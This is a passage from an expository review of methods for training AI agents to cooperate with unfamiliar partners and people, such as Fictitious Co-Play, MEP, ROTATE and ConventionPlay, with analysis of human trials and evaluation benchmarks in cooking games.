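At the start of a game, an FCP cooperator could be paired with any of the 96 partners in its pool, and the right move often depends on which one. An expert that puts a plate on the counter may be handing it over, while an untrained agent probably put it there at random.

### Identifying a partner from its actions

An ideal cooperator would keep a belief b(i), the probability that it has drawn partner i. In FCP, every partner starts at 1/96. Each time the partner takes an action a in a situation s, Bayes' rule revises the belief:

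new b(i) ∝ old b(i) × πᵢ(a | s)

When the cooperator sees its partner act, it considers partners who often take that action in that situation more likely, and the others less likely. Suppose the corridor pool contains one walker who steps to the right 90% of the time and another who does so 10% of the time. After one step to the right, the probability that the partner is the first walker rises from 50% to 90%, and after a second it reaches almost 99%. If the second step is to the left instead, the probability returns to 50%.

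The ideal cooperator then picks the move with the highest expected total reward, including the value of what the partner's reaction will reveal. For example, trying door A in the two-door game is an attempt to score that also tests the partner.

Nobody programs this calculation into an FCP cooperator. Its LSTM gradually learns to retain whatever information about the partner's behaviour leads to more reward. What it learns might be a rough version of the belief, or only a few useful habits, such as filling a pot that has stood empty for a while.

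Even an ideal cooperator loses something by not knowing its partner in advance. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, point out that a best response to a pool may earn less with a particular partner than a specialist would, because it has to adapt during the game. In the two-door game, specialists would earn 2 points with always-A, 2 with always-B and 0.6 with the idle partner, an average of 1.53. The best response to the pool averages 1.10, so it loses 0.43 points by not knowing its partner. One round is enough to identify any of these partners, so the loss would still be 0.43 in a game of 100 rounds, where specialists would average about 77. In a kitchen, however, partners can differ in many ways and may take much longer to identify.

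### Why a cooperator may never learn to adapt

Training doesn't always find the adaptive policy, even when one exists. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single best response often settles into a fixed way of playing that is passable with every partner.

A game of 16 rounds illustrates this. In each round, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob scores 1 point for guessing the number correctly and loses 1 for a wrong guess. Either player can instead opt out, which scores 0. Bob learns the true number after every round. Alice's code is a convention, one of 24 ways to match the four letters to the four numbers.

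A Bob with a good memory could score about 13 out of 16 with any of these codes. He would opt out whenever he saw an unfamiliar letter, note the answer, and guess correctly from then on. After three letters, he could deduce the fourth. But if all 24 codes are equally common, a Bob who ignores the past loses half a point per guess on average, so his best policy is to opt out every time. Early in training, the network has not yet learned to use its memory, so opting out scores better than guessing. Once Bob always opts out, he gets no further evidence that guessing could earn points.

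Ni and colleagues found that a single best-response Bob performed about as well as their own method when the pool of Alices was small but fell behind as the pool grew. This raises a concern for FCP, which relies on a large pool, because the extra conventions help only if the cooperator learns to tell them apart.

### Which partners to practise with

Zhao and colleagues object that when every partner is equally likely to be chosen, as in FCP, training can favour those who are easy to work with. Twenty extra points count the same with any partner, but they are usually easier to earn with a good cook than with a bad one.

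MEP therefore uses the rank formula that *PECAN* later applied to groups of checkpoints. With n individual partners, the lowest-scoring of which has rank n, the probability of drawing partner i is

p(i) = rank(i)^β / Σ rank(j)^β, summed over all n partners

A higher β favours difficult partners more strongly. Zhao and colleagues also considered making the probability proportional to 1 divided by the score, but chose ranks because they are more stable. The reason is clear from a pool of three partners with whom the cooperator currently scores 200, 100 and 2:

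| Sampling rule | Partner scoring 200 | Partner scoring 100 | Partner scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances (β = 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Ranks, β = 1 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Ranks, β = 3 | 3% | 22% | 75% |
| 1 divided by the score | 1% | 2% | 97% |

If FCP sampled partners by rank with β = 1, and its 32 untrained partners had the lowest scores, the cooperator would spend about 55% of its practice with them instead of a third.

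When β is very high, the cooperator trains only with the partner it currently scores lowest with, which amounts to maximising its lowest score over the pool. Zhao and colleagues show that this raises a guaranteed minimum score with every partner in the pool, and that a similar guarantee holds for a person who plays closely enough like one of them. But MEP's ranking, like *PECAN*'s, doesn't separate partners the cooperator plays badly with from partners with whom nobody could do better.

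Regret does. It is the score that a specialist would get with a partner, minus the score that the cooperator gets:

regret(π, πᵢ) = J(best response to πᵢ, πᵢ) − J(π, πᵢ)

The two-door game shows how much the choice of objective matters.

| Cooperator's plan | With always-A | With always-B | With idle | Average | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try A first, then respond | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
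| Toss a coin for the first door, then respond | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Work alone first, then respond | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.07 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Always work alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

If agents are judged by their lowest score, one that never cooperates is as good as one that works alone for a round and then joins its partner. Both score 0.6 with the idle partner, and their scores with the other partners don't count. Minimising the largest regret instead favours the coin toss, which also has the highest average score (tied with trying A first). Regret doesn't penalise an agent for the idle partner's uselessness, because a specialist would be equally limited by it.

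### Searching for the partners that cause trouble

A sampling rule can only choose partners already in the pool, while adversarial methods search for new ones that the cooperator handles badly. Rewarding a partner only for low scores would teach it to sabotage the task, so the difficulty is finding partners that are hard to work with but still trying to cooperate.

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) restricted the search to partners that a generative model can imitate. They recorded 100,000 games between agents from an MEP pool and trained a network to compress each game into a short list of numbers, then reproduce the player's actions from that list. A new list produces a new partner, often a blend of familiar ones. They then froze this model and trained a small second network, the adversary,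 to choose lists whose partners caused the most regret, while the cooperator trained with those partners.

Forty people then each played one game with each of six kinds of agent. In a kitchen where soup can contain onions or tomatoes, the adversarially trained agent scored 38% higher than the strongest earlier method, GAMMA. This comparison isolates the adversary's effect fairly well, because GAMMA draws its partners at random from a similar kind of model. In Counter Circuit, the two agents' scores did not differ significantly. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that both were already close to the best possible score there.

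An adversary that simply minimised the score kept choosing the same few partners, including one that stood still in a corner, and the resulting cooperator did worse. Freezing the model had ruled out deliberate sabotage, but the adversary could still choose partners that did nothing useful.

Their measure of regret can be far too low when the partner is a beginner. Finding a specialist for every partner would take a lot of compute, so they use the partner's score with a copy of itself instead. The novice in the *Space Invaders* experiment scored 878 with its own copy and 1,701 with a good helper. If a cooperator scored 900 with it, the true regret would be at least 801, but this measure would give −22. The adversary would then have no reason to choose the novice, even though the cooperator could still learn a lot from it. Training with FCP's past checkpoints would at least guarantee some practice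 with such partners.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, train a specialist alongside each new partner and don't limit the search to imitations of an existing pool. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Freeze the cooperator. Train a new partner and a specialist for it, so that the two do well together but the partner does badly with the cooperator.
2. Add the new partner to a permanent collection.
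3. Train the cooperator with partners drawn evenly from the whole collection.

Without further restrictions, the first step would again reward sabotage. Wang and colleagues therefore add the specialist's score to the partner's objective, with a weight λ. They prove that a partner which maximises this objective can reach at least

(λ × R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

with its specialist. R_max is the highest score that any pair can get, and R_min is the lowest score that any partner could cause with the current cooperator. If these are 200 and 0, λ = 1 guarantees at least 100 points and λ = 3 at least 150.

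Even so, a partner could cooperate only with its specialist. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that stops for the rest of the game if someone comes too close. Its specialist keeps its distance and scores well, so the guarantee holds, but nobody can make soup once the robot has stopped. Wang and colleagues prevent this by also measuring regret and competence from situations that arise when the partner plays with the cooperator. The partner must then remain useful to somebody in those situations too.

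In a small game with an explicit sabotage move, partners trained on ordinary regret were almost certain to use it in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while partners trained with the full objective almost never used it.

ROTATE had the highest average score with unfamiliar partners in a foraging game and four of the five standard kitchens. The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, where the best method trained partners to minimise the cooperator's score. Each cook in that kitchen can do the whole job alone, so learning to manage with a terrible partner teaches an agent most of what it needs. The same method came last in foraging and in Forced Coordination, where the cooperator earns no reward and learns little if its partner refuses to help.

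Training for the worst partner is useful when the cooperator can make up for that partner's failings. When success depends on both players, harder partners help only as long as they remain competent. In Counter Circuit, the best cooperators came from partners trained with intermediate values of λ, between the most cooperative and the most difficult. In foraging, more cooperative partners produced better cooperators. But all the test partners were competent by design, so these results don't show how well ROTATE prepares an agent for beginners.

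Regret can also be unavoidable. If two players must reach for different objects at the same moment, no policy works perfectly with both a partner who always takes the left one and a partner who always takes the right one. Repeatedly choosing the partner with the highest regret could waste much of the cooperator's practice on a problem it can't solve, so Wang and colleagues draw partners evenly from their collection. They keep the old partners so that the cooperator doesn't forget how to work with them. Discarding them lowered scores in every task except Asymmetric Advantages.

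### A specialist for each kind of partner

Ni and colleagues use a two-part agent instead of a static generalist. One part identifies the partner's strategy, and the other contains a separate specialist for each group of similar strategies.

The researchers group the training partners by how well the partners cooperate with one another. The similarity of agents A and B is their combined score in cross-play divided by their combined score in self-play. In the ring kitchen, where scores average 96 in cross-play and 214 in self-play, two agents with average scores would have a similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.99 in Cramped Room. A clustering algorithm uses these similarities to group the agents and chooses the number of groups. The researchers then train one best response for each group.

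The agent recognises a partner's group by predicting what the partner is about to do. The predictions cover 44 possible intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile or delivering a dish. A general network learns to make these predictions from games with every partner, and each group has its own network trained only on games with its members. During a game, the agent finds the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's, and uses that group's specialist to play. It starts with a random specialist because it has no evidence about the partner yet.

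Ni and colleagues trained ten partners with randomly altered rewards, which gave them different habits, and tested the agent with ten other partners in seven kitchens. The agent did at least as well as a single best response to the ten training partners in six kitchens when players could see everything, and in all seven when they could see only part of the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, they varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75. Both methods improved with more partners, but the specialists improved more. This fits the letter game, although the single best response did keep improving in the kitchen.

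Average scores were similar whether the recognition system used 44, 11, or 6 intentions, or even the six basic actions in place of intentions. Another method, CBPR, uses Bayes' rule to update an explicit belief about the partner's type. It more often chose the same move as the teammate with whom the partner had originally trained, yet it scored lower on average, so matching that teammate's moves more often evidently does not guarantee better cooperation.

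The test partners came from the same kind of training as those in the pool, so a suitable specialist probably existed. People may be harder to sort, since no participant in Sarkar and colleagues' study kept to a single convention.

### What no learning method can guarantee

All the methods so far train the cooperator to respond to a partner whose habits are fixed, but people also respond to the cooperator. A person who sees the agent walking clockwise may turn around just as the agent turns to follow the person, and the two then collide again.

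Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask whether a player can reliably learn to cooperate with any partner of this kind. The learner, Alice, and her partner, Bob, play the same simple game forever, and Alice knows the rewards but not Bob's strategy. The researchers compare her average reward with what she would have earned by choosing the best fixed action from the start.

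This is trivially impossible if Bob never forgives a mistake. Suppose he starts with an action that earns 2 points a round if Alice plays left. If she ever plays right, he switches permanently to a safe action that earns 1. Another Bob does the same with left and right reversed. Alice can't tell them apart before her first move, so the best she can guarantee is an average of 1.5 points a round.

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore assume that Bob always forgives. Whatever has happened so far, if Alice now sticks to one action forever, her long-run average will be the same as if she had played it from the beginning. But this may take any length of time, and that is enough to defeat her. Take a game with N actions in which both players earn 1 point when they choose the same one. Whatever learning method Alice uses, Bob can exploit one of two habits:

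- **Alice eventually settles on an action.** Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he matches one particular action whenever she has just played it and otherwise continues at random. He picks the action she was least likely to settle on, so she usually ends up with 1/N points a round when she could have had 1.
- **Alice never stops trying alternatives.** Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with each action. He plays at random for slightly longer than that and would then match her for as long as she stayed. She nearly always leaves too early to find out.

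Some methods may do either, depending on chance. Combining the two arguments shows that for any method, some forgiving Bob makes Alice fall short by at least

½ × [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²

points a round, where N is at least 3 and δ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions, the shortfall is about 0.32, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because Bob's strategy is tailored to Alice's learning method and he need not be trying to earn the reward. For methods that may either settle or keep exploring, a computer might not be able to carry out Bob's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some practical method could succeed with every forgiving partner that a computer can simulate. The theorem also does not prevent an agent from doing well on average over a given population of partners, which is all FCP is meant to do.

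Known methods work if there is a fixed limit on how long Bob takes to respond, but some reasonable partners have no such limit. For example, Bob might use fictitious play, which means he responds to the average of everything Alice has done. In one of Loftin and Oliehoek's games, if Alice has played left for 1,000 rounds, she must play right for more than 1,000 before he switches. A trial of 500 rounds would earn her nothing and would wrongly suggest that he can't adapt.

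Loftin and Oliehoek propose replacing the time limit with an assumption that Bob adapts for a sensible reason. In a cognitive hierarchy, for instance, players at level 0 don't adapt, players at level 1 respond to those at level 0, and players at level 2 respond to both. Bob can still be flexible under this assumption, but each of his habits has to make sense with some partner he could expect to meet. They leave finding learning methods with guarantees under this assumption to future work.

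### Training with partners who adapt

*ConventionPlay*, also co-written by Loftin, turns that hierarchy into a training method. Sriraman and colleagues compare the problem to two strangers who speak several languages, some better than others. An agent trained in the usual way replies in the first language it hears, because it has only trained with partners who each speak one language and has never had a reason to suggest another.

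The method begins with a pool of self-play agents and groups them into conventions by their cross-play scores. It then trains a second set of partners, each as a best response to agents from only some of those conventions. The final agent trains with both sets. Some of its partners will follow it to a better convention and others won't, and it has to find out which kind it is playing with.

The researchers tested the agents in three games: repeatedly choosing matching actions, meeting at a landmark, and building an object with a sequence of tools. The scores below are for the versions in which every convention has a different value. Each adaptive test partner can follow only some of the conventions.

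| Game | Test partners | FCP | MEP | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | Fixed | 37 | 30 | 37 |
| Matching actions | Adaptive | 24 | 46 | 53 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Fixed | 56 | 38 | 61 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Adaptive | 54 | 44 | 66 |
| Building an object | Fixed | 39 | 3 | 45 |
| Building an object | Adaptive | 14 | 1 | 54 |

In the matching game, most agents adopted a stubborn partner's action within three steps. ConventionPlay's agent kept trying alternatives for three to six steps, which wastes a little time if the partner can't change but helps if it can.

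The building game also showed that two agents that have both learned to follow can wait for each other indefinitely. When every way of building the object was worth the same, FCP and ConventionPlay both scored 83 with adaptive partners, while the six other agents scored between 2 and 54. FCP's past checkpoints may have helped, since an agent that has practised with partners that never start has a reason to start by itself. But any such benefit was unreliable, since FCP's score fell to 14 when the options had different values, and it varied greatly between training runs.

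Biswas and colleagues found the same tendency to wait in their three-salad game. The partners they had trained to go along with the other cook's choice committed to a salad only after the other cook had in 85.5% of games. NestRL's final agent, trained with these partners, learned to commit first and did so in 79.6% of games. The partner followed in 84% of the games it led. Agents trained by earlier methods went first in only 23% to 46% of games.

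When each partner could make only some of the salads, the agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it to test whether its partner could use it. Partners that could use it fetched the matching ingredient after about 12 steps, compared with 29 for the others. The agent succeeded in 77% of games overall, but it did much worse when its first choice was wrong. It switched to a different salad in 61% of those games, and 21% of the switches led to success, so it recovered in about one in eight of them.

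Biswas and colleagues also tested NestRL with 25 people, who played two rounds of five games with each of two agents. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE, the strongest of the earlier methods. The success rate with NestRL tended to rise over the five games, while the rate with PACE stayed flat.

The two agents differed in both their networks and their training partners, so the human trial can't show which was responsible. The simulations suggest it was the partners, since the same networks did better with unfamiliar adaptive agents after training with adaptive partners (the NestRL network's success rate rose from 63% to 82%). But NestRL's final agent never trains with a fixed partner, while ConventionPlay keeps some fixed partners in its training pool. That could matter when working with a person who has already decided which salad to make.

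## What tests with unfamiliar agents and with people found

Strouse and colleagues compared FCP with three other training methods: self-play, population play, and practice with a model cloned from human play. All four methods used the same learning algorithm and network, so the agents differed only in their training partners. In the tests, the agents played first with unfamiliar programs and then with people.

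### Games with held-out agents

The held-out partners were the same three groups as in the test without past checkpoints: the human proxy, the 60 varied self-play agents and the five untrained agents. Five agents from each method played ten 540-step games with each partner in each kitchen. The 60 self-play agents alone played 15,000 games per method.

FCP delivered the most soup with every group of partners in every kitchen. Ordonez puts the improvement over earlier methods at twofold or more. FCP even beat the clone-trained agent when each was paired with the human proxy, although the clone-trained agent had practised with a model built from the same set of recordings as the proxy. FCP's lead was largest with untrained partners. An advantage was likely there because FCP had practised with similar agents, but Strouse and colleagues were surprised by how badly the other agents performed.

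Two features of the design weaken these results a little. Strouse and colleagues used games with held-out agents to decide which agents to try with people, and they chose to use 32 training runs after seeing scores with the human proxy, so the proxy was used both to develop the method and to test it. Also, all five population-play agents had trained together in one group, while the other methods' agents came from separate runs. If the group had developed an unusual habit, all five would have shared it.

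### The trial with 114 people

The researchers recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. After a tutorial and a practice game, each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with a different kind of agent in each of a kitchen's four games. The trial had five kinds of agent because it included FCP agents trained without past checkpoints. Each person played with all five kinds, so a few very good or very bad players could not skew the results in favour of one method.

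Participants earned 10 cents for each soup. Their average bonus of $6.74 implies about 67 soups in 20 games, or 3.4 per game. After every second game, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred, and how strongly, on a five-point scale.

People delivered significantly more soup with FCP than with any of the other agents (p < 0.001 each time). The published t-statistics also give a rough idea of the size of the differences. Each kind of agent played about 456 games (114 × 20 / 5), and the gap between two kinds, measured in standard deviations, is roughly

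gap ≈ t × √(2/456)

Participants stated a preference between each pair of agent types about 114 times, so the matching effect size estimate for preferences is t / √114. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| FCP compared with | Deliveries: t | Deliveries: gap | Preference: t | Preference: gap | Preference: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 12.3 | 0.81 | 4.9 | 0.46 | < 0.001 |
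| Population play | 8.2 | 0.54 | 2.5 | 0.23 | 0.011 |
| Clone-trained agent | 7.8 | 0.52 | 2.0 | 0.19 | 0.047 |
| FCP without past checkpoints | 14.4 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.28 | 0.003 |

The kitchens differ in how much soup anyone can make in them, which adds to the standard deviation. Within a single kitchen, the gaps in deliveries could be larger than they appear in the table.

The last row confirms with people that past checkpoints matter, as the ablation had found with agents.

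The preference for FCP over the clone-trained agent only just reached significance. Strouse and colleagues adjusted the delivery results for multiple comparisons but mention no adjustment for the preferences. This result would not be significant under a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons, which requires p to be below 0.0125, though all four would be under the less strict Holm correction. The abstract describes a "strong subjective preference" for FCP over all the other methods, which is reasonable for self-play but an overstatement for the clone-trained agent. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, participants sometimes preferred other agents to FCP.

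### How the agents behaved with people

Strouse and colleagues examined the recorded games to find out why FCP did better. FCP agents moved in 35% of time steps, and they moved more often than any other agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. The researchers take this as a sign that FCP agents got stuck less often. One participant said that some partners seemed to know they had to walk around, while others stood still until the person moved out of the way.

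Movement is only indirect evidence of coordination, since an agent can also move around aimlessly. Kang and colleagues recorded collisions directly in their later trial of state blocking.

People rarely moved. An agent that has practised only with quick, fully trained partners has little experience of a cook who stands still. FCP, however, had trained with such cooks in its pool, and the clone-trained agent had trained with a clone that behaved this way.

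Pot use gives clearer evidence. In kitchens with two pots, the researchers measured the difference between each pot's share of a player's use. A score of 0 means the player used both pots equally, and 1 means the player used only one. People averaged 0.14 and FCP 0.11, so FCP used one pot about 55.5% of the time. All the other agents strongly favoured one pot, as Carroll and colleagues had already seen in self-play agents.

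Some comments were about things that neither measure captures. One person liked partners who kept to one role, such as filling the pot, because that left the other player a clear job. Another, who moved around slowly, preferred partners who accepted tomatoes and plates handed to them.

### What the trial leaves open

All the games were played in one cooking simulator, in kitchens where the agents had trained. The agents' reward was specified in advance, and people were paid for each soup, so both had the same aim. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that the method may well produce poor partners if a task's reward fits poorly with how people approach the task.

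The sessions were also short. A person spent one minute with a given kind of agent in a given kitchen, which is enough to test how well they work together at first but not whether they improve with practice. A later trial in *CooT* (2025) had 36 people play eight games in a row with each agent so that the agents could learn from earlier games.

The clone-trained agent was not a strong example of training with human data, because it practised with a single clone that had learned from only about ten minutes of play per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues note that another team's agents became more robust after practising with several clones, and that combining such clones with FCP might work better than either method alone. The trial shows that FCP can beat training with one clone built from little human data, but it does not show that human data is unnecessary.

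### FCP rebuilt by other groups

By June 2022, Strouse and colleagues had not released their code, according to Ordonez. Other groups therefore wrote their own versions, usually as a baseline for a new method, and trained them for far less time. The largest later trial with people is by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*. (This is not the Wang behind ROTATE.)

| Version | Partner pool | Training steps | Tested with | Result for FCP |
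|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 96 policies | 1 billion per agent | 114 people | First of five |
| Wang and colleagues | 12, 24 or 36 | 50, 80 or 100 million | 145 people | Second of five in both kitchens |
| *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* | 36 policies | 100 million per agent | Human proxies | Close to MEP in two of three kitchens |
| Zhao and colleagues | 30 policies from 10 runs | 11 million per agent | Human proxy and people | Behind MEP |
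| Ordonez | 8 runs, two saved copies of each | 2.5 million per partner, 3.75 million for the cooperator | Human proxy | Slightly ahead of self-play |

Zhao and colleagues tested FCP and MEP with people on Mechanical Turk and found that MEP scored higher on average across the five kitchens. MEP also did about as well as two people playing together. They list 11 million training steps for MEP, about a ninetieth of what each of the original FCP agents received. They conclude that FCP needs a relatively large population to work well, but their comparison doesn't settle whether it simply needed more training.

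*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* helps answer that because it gave both methods the same pool size and the same 100 million steps. It tested them with the human proxies that Carroll and colleagues released. The table gives the average reward per game, with the agent starting in each of the two positions in turn.

| Kitchen and starting position | Best score published before | FCP, retrained | MEP, retrained |
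|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages, first | 141 | 283 | 292 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, second | 85 | 204 | 203 |
| Coordination Ring, first | 93 | 161 | 162 |
| Coordination Ring, second | 107 | 161 | 164 |
| Counter Circuit, first | 55 | 96 | 109 |
| Counter Circuit, second | 56 | 93 | 111 |

The retrained FCP scored 1.5 to 2.4 times as much with these proxies as the best previously reported agent trained by any method. MEP's lead almost disappeared except in Counter Circuit, where FCP was 12% to 17% behind. The results in earlier papers evidently reflected undertraining to a large extent.

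The number of games run in parallel during training matters as well as the total number of steps, because more parallel games give the network a larger batch of experience for each update. The same researchers found that with 50 or 100 games at a time, training of their own method became unstable and failed altogether in three kitchens, so they used 300 for every method. A smaller team that rebuilds FCP on one graphics card might get a poor agent just because it runs too few games at once.

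Ordonez set out to check FCP and had no rival method to promote, so the thesis is the closest to an independent reproduction. Ordonez tried pools from 4, 8 and 16 runs within the same total training budget, and eight runs gave the best result with the human proxy. With more runs, each partner got less training, and the partners in the 16-run pool may have been too unskilled to teach the cooperator much. The cooperator's score with the proxy was still rising slowly when training ended.

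None of these groups repeated the original experiment at full size, but the evidence that FCP beats self-play is still fairly good. The result has held up across several teams, training budgets and test partners, though the margin ranges from slight to very large. How FCP compares with the newer methods is much less certain, because the versions of FCP differ in how they choose checkpoints, whether the agent has a memory, whether it sees the whole kitchen, and whether one network must learn all five kitchens. Authors also have more reason to tune their own method than a baseline.

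### What different test partners can miss

The same agents can rank differently depending on their partner. Most papers use several kinds of test. In November 2026, for example, Zhang and colleagues used cross-play, a human proxy and real people.

Cross-play is easy to run and needs no human data, but agents from separate runs of the same method may still share habits. Wang and colleagues compared two pools of self-play agents trained from different seeds and found that the agents behaved in much the same ways. This casts some doubt on one of the original FCP tests, because its 60 held-out self-play agents were trained with the same procedure as FCP's own partners and may have behaved much like them despite having different seeds.

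Some researchers instead pair the finished agents of several methods with one another. An agent may then meet partners from its own training pool, or even a copy of itself, which are not unfamiliar partners. Leaving those pairs out gives each method a slightly different set of partners.

Human proxies are at least based on human play, but like any clone they have a narrow range of behavior and do not adapt. Pairing an agent with an untrained partner tests whether it can manage alone, which gives little evidence of how it would share work with a competent person.

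Scripted partners follow a programmer's rules, so they can have habits that neither a clone nor a self-play agent would show. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, FCP scored 161 in the ring kitchen with the human proxy, 109 with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counters, and 94 with one that kept putting dishes there.

The choice of script can also change which method scores higher, so testing with only one script can mislead. In Counter Circuit, MEP scored 89 to FCP's 64 with the onion cook, but 53 to FCP's 57 with the dish cook. Writing many scripts for a complicated task takes a lot of work, and nobody knows how often a real partner would behave like any of them.

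### How ZSC-Eval chooses its partners

Wang and colleagues built ZSC-Eval to produce a varied set of test partners automatically. It works in three steps.

First, it trains many candidate partners, each with its own taste for certain events in the game. A candidate's reward is

r_w = r + Σ wₖ × (1 if event k happens, otherwise 0)

Here r is the ordinary game reward and wₖ is the candidate's weight for event k. A cook with a weight of −20 for picking up a dish will leave the serving to its partner. At most three events have nonzero weights, which limits bizarre behaviour, and the game reward discourages sabotage. Each candidate trains with a second agent that receives only the game reward and so learns a best response to the candidate. ZSC-Eval discards any candidate that cannot deliver a single soup even with its best response.

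The second step picks up to 30 of as many as 194 candidates. Two partners can behave very differently and still need the same help: one cook that only fetches onions and another that only fills pots both need someone to serve. ZSC-Eval therefore looks for candidates whose best responses differ. It describes each best response by a list of how often various events occur, calculates the similarity of every pair of lists, and favours sets for which the determinant of the resulting table is large. For two lists scaled to length 1 with similarity c, the determinant is

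1 × 1 − c × c = 1 − c²

This measure is 0 if the best responses are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The toolkit also adds earlier checkpoints as weaker partners, which earn about half as much with the same best response.

Finally, ZSC-Eval divides the tested agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response, because some partners limit how much the team can score. Suppose the highest possible score is 60 with a weak partner and 300 with a strong one. An agent that scores 50 with the weak partner and 200 with the strong one averages 125, while an agent that scores 20 and 240 averages 130. But the first agent reaches an average of 75% of the highest possible score, and the second reaches 57%.

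The toolkit combines the ratios by averaging the middle half of them. This makes the result more stable but leaves out the worst quarter, where an agent's complete failures with some partners would appear. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the spread of results as well as the average.

### How well test partners predict results with people

Wang and colleagues then had 145 people play with seven kinds of agent in two kitchens, for about a minute with each. The researchers ranked five of the methods by score with people and by score with three kinds of artificial partner. The five were FCP, MEP, self-play, HSP and COLE. HSP, from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, trains with partners that have hidden preferences, and COLE builds up its pool over many generations.

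The last column uses Spearman's correlation to measure agreement with the human ranking. For five methods, the correlation is 1 − Σd²/20, where d is the difference between a method's two ranks.

| Kitchen | Test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| Coordination Ring | ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
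| Coordination Ring | Human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| Counter Circuit | ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

Self-play came last in every test, which makes all the test partners look better at predicting results with people than they are. Most researchers already expect self-play to lose and want to know how the other methods compare. When self-play is excluded, agreement with the human ranking in Counter Circuit falls to 0.2 for tests with the human proxy and −0.8 for tests with self-play agents, which nearly reversed the order found with people.

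ZSC-Eval did better than the proxy in Counter Circuit and no better in the ring. That is encouraging, but five methods in two kitchens are a small sample, and ranks don't show how large the gaps between methods are.

When paired with people, FCP ranked second in both kitchens, ahead of two newer methods each time. It did less well in the full ZSC-Eval benchmark, which compared seven methods across nine kitchens and three pool sizes. In those 27 comparisons, FCP ranked first once and third 12 times, while HSP ranked first 13 times.

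However, the benchmark may favour HSP. Wang and colleagues note that HSP builds its training partners much as ZSC-Eval builds its test partners, by rewarding them for particular events. They criticise the same kind of overlap in tests with self-play agents. HSP also came third with people in the ring layout, which suggests that its lead in the benchmark overstates its advantage.

On the benchmark, agents trained with this whole family of methods did worse, relative to the best possible score, with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Larger pools also helped less with the experts, and FCP gained nothing when its pool grew from 24 to 36. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pools contain too few distinct kinds of expert, which is consistent with how FCP relies on random seeds to produce different conventions.

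They also tried a football exercise in which three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. FCP reached 78% of the best possible score, compared with 20% for self-play and 81% for the top method. FCP's gap to the top method was well within the margin of error. The exercise gives some evidence that FCP works outside the kitchen setting, although its agents trained specifically for football.

### Hints that people understand and programs ignore

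In games that depend on communication, tests among programs can miss how people interpret messages. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) studied this in Hanabi, where people often read more into a hint than its literal content. For instance, they may take a hint about one card as a suggestion to play it.

For every card played, the researchers calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. They then compared the average with what happened:

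convention gap = predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

In pairs of people, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. In games among rule-based programs, the gap was −0.6 points.

People also did much better with some programs than with others. With three programs as partners, the cards people chose had similar predicted failure rates, between 38% and 41%. But the actual failure rate was 34.4% with a program that gave hints without reasoning about intentions, and as low as 14.4% with programs that did. A trial among programs that never infer implied meanings would not show the benefit of these better hints.

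This doesn't show that cross-play between learned agents has the same blind spot. The programs in the simulated games followed fixed rules, and most of the cards they played were already known to be safe. Fukushima and colleagues found that the gap ranged from 1.6 to 21.7 points in a family of learned agents designed to interpret one another's actions to different depths.

### When score and preference disagree

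People's preferences didn't always match how well they scored with each agent. In the FCP trial, they delivered about the same amount of soup with the clone-trained agent as with the population-play agent, but clearly preferred the clone-trained one (p = 0.003). They also liked FCP without past checkpoints more than its deliveries would suggest. It trailed full FCP in deliveries by, if anything, more than self-play did, but people's preference for full FCP over it was weaker than their preference for full FCP over self-play.

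Fukushima and colleagues cite a similar result in Hanabi. In a 2021 trial by Siu and colleagues, people preferred rule-based partners to learned ones, although they scored about the same with both.

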